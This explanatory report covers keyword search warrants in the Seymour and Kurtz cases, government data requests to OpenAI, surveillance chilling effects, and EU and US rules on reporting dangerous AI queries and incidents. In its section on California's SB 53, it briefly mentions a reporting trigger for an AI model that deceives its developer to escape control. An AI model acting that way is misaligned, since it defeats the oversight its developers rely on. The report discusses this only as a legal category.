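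The choice of search term largely determines how many innocent people the police will look at. If ten people searched for a remote house in the week before a burglary and one of them was the burglar, each has a 10% chance of being the burglar. If the police asked for everyone who searched for "pipe bomb" and got 50,000 names, including one bomber, each person would have a 0.002% chance of being the bomber. Two state supreme courts have ruled on narrow warrants, which sought people who had searched for a home address.

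### People v. Seymour

In August 2020 a house fire in Denver killed five people. A neighbour's camera recorded three masked figures with what looked like a gas canister. After two months and at least 23 search warrants the police had no suspects, so they guessed that the arsonists had looked up the address beforehand.

In their first keyword warrant, the police asked Google for the names, birth dates and other details of everyone who had searched for any of nine versions of the address in the previous 15 days. Google refused because its policy was to provide an anonymised list first. It also refused a second version, which included a request for two days of each user's location data. The third was limited to device identifiers and IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and Google supplied records of 61 searches by eight accounts.

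Five of the accounts had IP addresses in Colorado, and the police got those users' names with another warrant. One user was a relative of the victims, and the police ruled out a second after further inquiries. Prosecutors charged the other three, including Gavin Seymour, with murder. At least two of the five had therefore looked up the house for some other reason.

Seymour asked the courts to exclude the evidence. In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour*, Justice Hood (2023) wrote for four of the seven judges, who held that the state constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history even when the police see only an IP address, because an IP address leads easily to a name. AOL's numbers could also be traced easily to names. The majority likened reading online through a search engine to buying a book, which people may avoid if the authorities can watch, and held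 that courts must examine such warrants with particular care.

The majority found the warrant specific enough. It assumed, without deciding, that the police had needed probable cause, meaning a good factual reason for suspicion, against each individual user and had lacked it. It still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith while the law was unsettled. Dagens reports that the court found the warrant defective, but the court only assumed that it was.

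Justice Márquez, joined by one colleague, dissented. She called the technique a "digital dragnet" and argued that Google had searched the private histories of a billion people to comply with the warrant, with no reason to suspect any of them. She considered it a modern form of the general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the framers of the US Constitution meant to abolish. Justice Berkenkotter agreed that the search was unconstitutional but accepted the good-faith argument, while warning that the police could not reasonably rely on it in future. Three of the seven judges thought the warrant invalid, and none held that the police had shown probable cause.

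### Commonwealth v. Kurtz

The Pennsylvania case began in 2016, when a man abducted and raped a woman who lived in a small rural development near Milton. With no clear leads, state police obtained a warrant to identify anyone who had searched for her name or address in the week before the attack.

Google identified 14 IP addresses. Somebody using one of them had searched for the woman's address twice, a few hours before the attack. The police traced that IP address to the home of John Kurtz, a prison guard. They watched him, picked up a cigarette butt he had thrown away and matched its DNA to the attacker's. Kurtz confessed to this rape and to attacks on four other women. He is serving 59 to 280 years.

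In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the use of the warrant, but its judges disagreed on why. Three of the seven, led by Justice Wecht, held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches. They relied on the third-party doctrine, under which the US Constitution does not usually protect information a person has voluntarily given to someone else. Wecht wrote that a person who wants to learn about dinosaurs privately can go to a library.

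Chief Justice Todd (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, thought the court did not need to decide that question, because the police had a valid warrant. The house was remote, the woman's husband was working a night shift, and the police believed the attacker had planned the crime, so it was reasonable to infer that he had looked her up. Two other judges also decided the case on probable cause. One of them, Justice Mundy (2025), added that she would agree with Wecht about privacy if she had to choose.

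Justice Donohue (2025), the only dissenter, called treating Google as a mere convenience "divorced from reality." She described a stored search history as a "virtual current biography" and noted that Google keeps signed-in users' histories for 18 months by default. She would have excluded the evidence because the police had no facts suggesting that the attacker had used Google.

Much of the disagreement over probable cause is about what the probability refers to. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the attacker had looked up the woman on Google. That is a fair probability of finding evidence somewhere in Google's database, which is roughly how Todd framed the question. Divided among 14 IP addresses, it is under 4% each. Divided among Google's 274 million American users before the database was searched, it is about 1 in 550 million each. No keyword warrant could meet a requirement for individual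 suspicion, because police use these warrants when they do not have a suspect.

Márquez's answer fits the purpose of a warrant better, but it would have left Kurtz unidentified for longer, perhaps permanently. The Denver and Pennsylvania warrants are about as defensible as keyword warrants get, because they covered searches for private addresses over a week or two and each produced a short list. A ruling that allows them should not by itself justify a request for everyone who searched for abortion pills or a poison.

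Law professor Orin Kerr considers the privacy question close. In *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), he points out that the Colorado majority and Wecht both relied on Google's terms of service to reach opposite conclusions.

### Later decisions

The US Supreme Court has not ruled on keyword warrants. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it considered a related tool, the geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a certain place. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had asked Google which devices were within 150 metres of it over about an hour, as Police1 explains in *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment*.

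The court ruled 6–3 that obtaining this location history is a search under the Constitution, even though users had chosen to let Google record it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

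The decision weakens Wecht's argument, which rested on the idea that internet users choose to hand over their data. It does not settle the matter, because typing a question is more deliberate than carrying a phone. The decision also might not have helped Seymour or Kurtz, since the police had warrants in both cases.

In October 2026 Google was challenging a keyword warrant from the Las Vegas police in a homicide case, as Aldrete (2026) reported in *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*.

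### Government requests to OpenAI

Authorities ask AI companies for data too. OpenAI publishes counts every six months.

| Kind of request | July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payment records | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations and files | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
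| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 in half a year, or about two and a half times. ChatGPT's user base grew by less than that, so investigators have probably become more aware of what it stores. The numbers are still tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Requests under US national security law are counted separately, and OpenAI is allowed to report them only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for late 2025.

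OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent before OpenAI hands over conversations, except in an emergency. The company tells the user beforehand unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to. The policy also requires each request to identify the accounts concerned. A demand for everyone who had asked ChatGPT about ricin could not identify the accounts, so OpenAI would have grounds to resist it. But a court could override the company's policy.

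### Do people stop asking?

The best evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. People suddenly learned that the government might be watching what they read.

Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and checks whether the numbers then depart from it:

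views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so c is the sudden change and d is the change in the trend, and both were negative. Views had risen to about 3.0 million a month just before the revelations, then fell to about 2.2 million within two months, a drop of roughly 27%.

Some of that drop may have occurred anyway, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had caused intense interest in terrorism that would have faded by the summer. Fading interest does not explain the lasting change in the trend as well.

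Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), used Google's figures on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how much trouble each term might cause with the US government and how embarrassing it would be if others found out. Searches for the terms that seemed most likely to cause trouble fell by a few per cent relative to the others. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. The effect is smaller than the one Penney found, but probably a better guide to everyday searching, because the study covers far more topics and includes harmless terms for comparison.

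Neither study involved chatbots or a company that reads conversations to protect its users. People may accept this kind of monitoring more readily than government surveillance, but they may fear it more if they think a question about suicide could bring the police to their door.

Even a modest chilling effect would distort a company's figures. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week, or 0.15%, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a news story about police referrals led a fifth of them to hide these signs, the measured rate would fall to 0.12%. OpenAI would count 240,000 fewer people at risk each week and might credit a new model or safeguard, even though nobody was safer.

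Those 240,000 people would also no longer see a helpline number or encouragement to tell someone. Some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them, but others turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else to ask.

Surveillance does not necessarily deter the people it is meant to catch. Kurtz looked up his victim's address from his home internet connection three years after Snowden's revelations.

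## What the law requires companies to look for and report

The police in Denver and Pennsylvania had to ask Google for its users' searches, but some laws require companies to examine risks themselves or report events before anyone asks. The main European one is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which explicitly covers very large search engines. Newer laws in the EU, California and New York apply to companies that develop AI models. Most of these laws don't require a company to report that a user has asked a dangerous question.

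### The Digital Services Act

The strictest part of the DSA applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates them as very large online platforms or very large online search engines, and did so for Google Search and Bing in April 2023. Google now reports more than 364 million EU users for Search, and Microsoft reports about 172 million for Bing.

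Every year, a designated company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from how its service is designed, how it works and how people use it, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. These include risks to public security, public health, children and users' mental well-being. The company must take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them, considering how those steps affect freedom of expression. An outside auditor checks its compliance each year, and approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

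A company whose search engine receives 10,000 searches a day about making poisons might have to assess whether the results endanger the public, but it would not have to report the people who searched. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also bars governments from imposing a general obligation on these companies to monitor what users send or store.

### What Google and Microsoft disclose about dangerous queries

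Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. The company drew up 42 risk statements and applied 39 of them to Search. For each, it estimated how severe and likely the harm would be without safeguards, then how much risk remained with the safeguards in place.

None of the 42 statements mentions weapons, poisons or drug combinations. The closest ones cover terrorism, illegal online behaviour, and content that "enables, assists, or promotes practices harmful to health". Google may have considered poisons under one of these headings, but readers cannot tell from the statements whether it did.

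Before Google Search generates an AI Overview, classifiers check the query for signs that the user wants forbidden content. Google's examples include hate speech, sexually explicit material, violence and information about private individuals. Google describes invented facts in AI Overviews as "very rare" but gives no rate. It also says some safeguards came from lessons learned in the US launch, but doesn't list the lessons.

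Google accepts that some risk will remain for people who deliberately look for harmful material. If a query clearly asks for a particular kind of page, Google thinks Search should return it unless the law or a narrow policy forbids it. This is a good argument for ordinary links, since toxicologists need to find pages about ricin, but it is weaker for AI Overviews, because Google's own model writes the answer. Google partly recognises this by applying stricter rules to search features, which users may find more credible than a list of links.

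The most useful measurement concerns searches for child sexual abuse material. When Google showed a prominent warning that such images are illegal, the number of queries after which the user clicked on nothing rose by 20–27%, and follow-up searches for the material fell by 15%. Some of those follow-up searches may have moved to another search engine, where Google could not see them. Google also says it got better at recognising searches about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, but gives no figures.

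Microsoft describes a similar system in its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026. Classifiers flag queries and prompts that could unexpectedly expose users to self-harm, violence, hateful content or misleading information. Bing may then withhold the AI's answer, change the subject, or send the user to traditional search results. Microsoft tracks how often the classifiers block too much or too little, but the report doesn't give those rates.

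In a footnote, Microsoft argues that these checks are not generally "content moderation" under the DSA, because Bing does not host the queries and its users do not write the answers. If that is right, the Act's rules on publishing moderation figures do not cover much of the monitoring that matters for dangerous queries. The report does disclose 31 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content, 19 of which concerned prohibited products.

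Microsoft also says its second and third yearly assessments rated Bing's remaining risks to public health and public security as low. Outsiders have little basis for judging those ratings without the classifiers' error rates.

In May 2024, the Commission demanded internal documents about Bing's generative AI features because it suspected a breach of the DSA, according to EUbusiness. It was concerned about false answers, deepfakes and the manipulation of voters. *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025) reported in August that Google had submitted a separate risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU and that the Commission was reviewing it. The research group AlgorithmWatch called the details of Google's assessment "mysterious" and used the DSA to request data on how many people still visit websites after a search.

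By 24 July 2026, the European Commission had listed four information requests for Google Search and four for Bing, but no formal proceedings against either. It had fined X, Temu and AliExpress. The lack of proceedings may be because the two search engines comply, or because the Commission has had other priorities.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

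It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover, because a person describing suicidal plans or asking how to make ricin may get an answer without any web search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the designation may leave most conversations uncovered. A request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not.

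Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the duties could reach further. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and a company must also assess its service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

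The broader reading makes more sense for safety. A user might ask which local mushrooms are poisonous, and the model searches the web to answer. The user might then ask how to extract the toxin, and the model answers without searching. An assessment that covered only the first answer would miss the dangerous second answer.

If the broader reading prevails, researchers could ask for some of the figures missing from OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress, such as how often its classifiers were wrong. They would have to show that the data would help them study a systemic risk. However, Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС* that badly chosen changes could restrict users' freedom of expression and access to information.

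Better reporting will also require clearer categories. OpenAI counts warnings to users under "suspension", and one piece of content can produce several recorded actions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Treating every suspension as a banned user would therefore overestimate the number of bans. OpenAI received no orders from EU countries to act against illegal content in 2025.

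### Reporting incidents involving AI models

The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the largest models, which use the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect in January 2027 and follows much of the Californian law, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

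| Law | Events that trigger a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | The model's involvement in a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or major disruption of critical infrastructure; also a serious security breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
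| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it; certain cases in which a model deceives its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

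A dangerous request would not normally count as an incident under any of these laws. The user who asked ChatGPT about ricin and mentioned killing their parents had not yet caused any of the harms in the table. A usable answer would not by itself be an incident either.

The EU's AI Act covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death, so a case like Sam Nelson's, if it happened in the EU, might require a report once the company learned that its model could have been involved. The report would come after the death and would describe a failure of the product.

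California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Neither a single overdose nor a shooting that killed eight people would qualify. The 24-hour rule applies only when there is already a critical safety incident, so a user being about to attack a school would not trigger it by itself.

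Only one of California's reporting triggers does not require an injury or other harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to learn about dangerous models, so the reports will provide evidence about product failures but very little about dangerous users.

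A different California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports will not include users' names.

### The child-safety duty in US federal law

US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. Providers must report the material as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Since 2024 they have also had to report apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children. A very large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

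No equivalent federal law requires an AI company to report a user who asks about a poison or describes a planned attack. The Stored Communications Act restricts when providers can disclose users' messages, but it allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. If the Act applies to chatbot conversations, it permits OpenAI to tell the police about a user in such an emergency but does not require it to. This exception may help explain why OpenAI's own standard requires an imminent risk.

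OpenAI made about 700 child-safety reports a day from January to June 2026 (126,597 in total), compared with about two referrals a day to law enforcement from July to September (200 or more in total).

Much of this difference is unrelated to the law, because an abusive image is far easier to recognise than a real threat. OpenAI also sent only 947 child-safety reports in the first half of 2024, even though the duty already existed. Since then, ChatGPT has gained users and new ways to upload images, and OpenAI has improved its detection. The duty applies to material that a company finds, and how much it finds depends largely on its product and detection methods.

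The law does not require providers to search for abusive material, and the reason is constitutional. If the government forced companies to search users' messages, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police, and prosecutors could lose evidence the companies had obtained without a warrant. A federal duty to report threats would therefore probably have to cover only threats a company already knows about. Such a duty would have been enough in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations.

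### Proposals for a duty to warn

Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, legislators in Canada and the United States have proposed requiring AI companies to report users who threaten violence. Such a requirement would replace each company's private threshold for reporting with a public one, and executives worried about publicity would be less free to overrule their investigators.

Companies that see dangerous queries are usually compared to psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended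 victim.

In Canada, the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Smith v. Jones* allows a similar exception to the confidentiality between lawyers and their clients. The exception depends on whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk is of death or serious harm, and whether it is imminent. The court permitted disclosure in such cases but did not require it.

A therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while a company's reviewers have only the text and may not know who wrote it. The comparison therefore supports a duty only for cases that people have reviewed carefully. It also suggests that warning the police may not be enough, since they had questioned Poddar before the killing.

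Article 18 of the EU's DSA already requires a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at its users' request, to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The crime does not have to be imminent. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper on ChatGPT's position under the DSA, points out that the Act does not place search engines in any of its three categories of intermediary, one of which is hosting services. ChatGPT is arguably also a hosting service because it stores users' conversations, but its designation as a search engine does not settle the matter. If Article 18 applies, OpenAI may have a stricter duty to report a user in Paris than one in British Columbia.

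The best argument against a broad duty is that penalties would encourage companies to report too much. A company that could be fined for missing an attacker, but not for reporting a harmless person, would have a strong incentive to report doubtful cases. In the invented example from the discussion of Tumbler Ridge, 72 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones remained after the first review. Further investigation left 65 dangerous users and 50 harmless ones. A company afraid of a fine might skip that step and report all 1,072. The police would then hear about 7 more dangerous people and 950 more harmless ones.

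A duty could also discourage monitoring. If a company has a legal obligation only when it knows of a threat, it can avoid the obligation by reading fewer conversations or not storing them. Users might become more guarded too, as some did after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance.

A sensible law would therefore require a report only when trained reviewers who have read the whole conversation believe that a user poses a credible threat to someone's life, even if the user has not named a date. It would protect companies that report in good faith and penalise them only for failing to report a case that meets this standard. To discourage careless reporting, it would require companies to publish how many users they reported and how many of those reports the police considered justified.

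In the United States, Congress might also have to widen the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. Otherwise, a state law could require a company to report a threat that is credible but not imminent, while federal law forbids the company to disclose the conversation.
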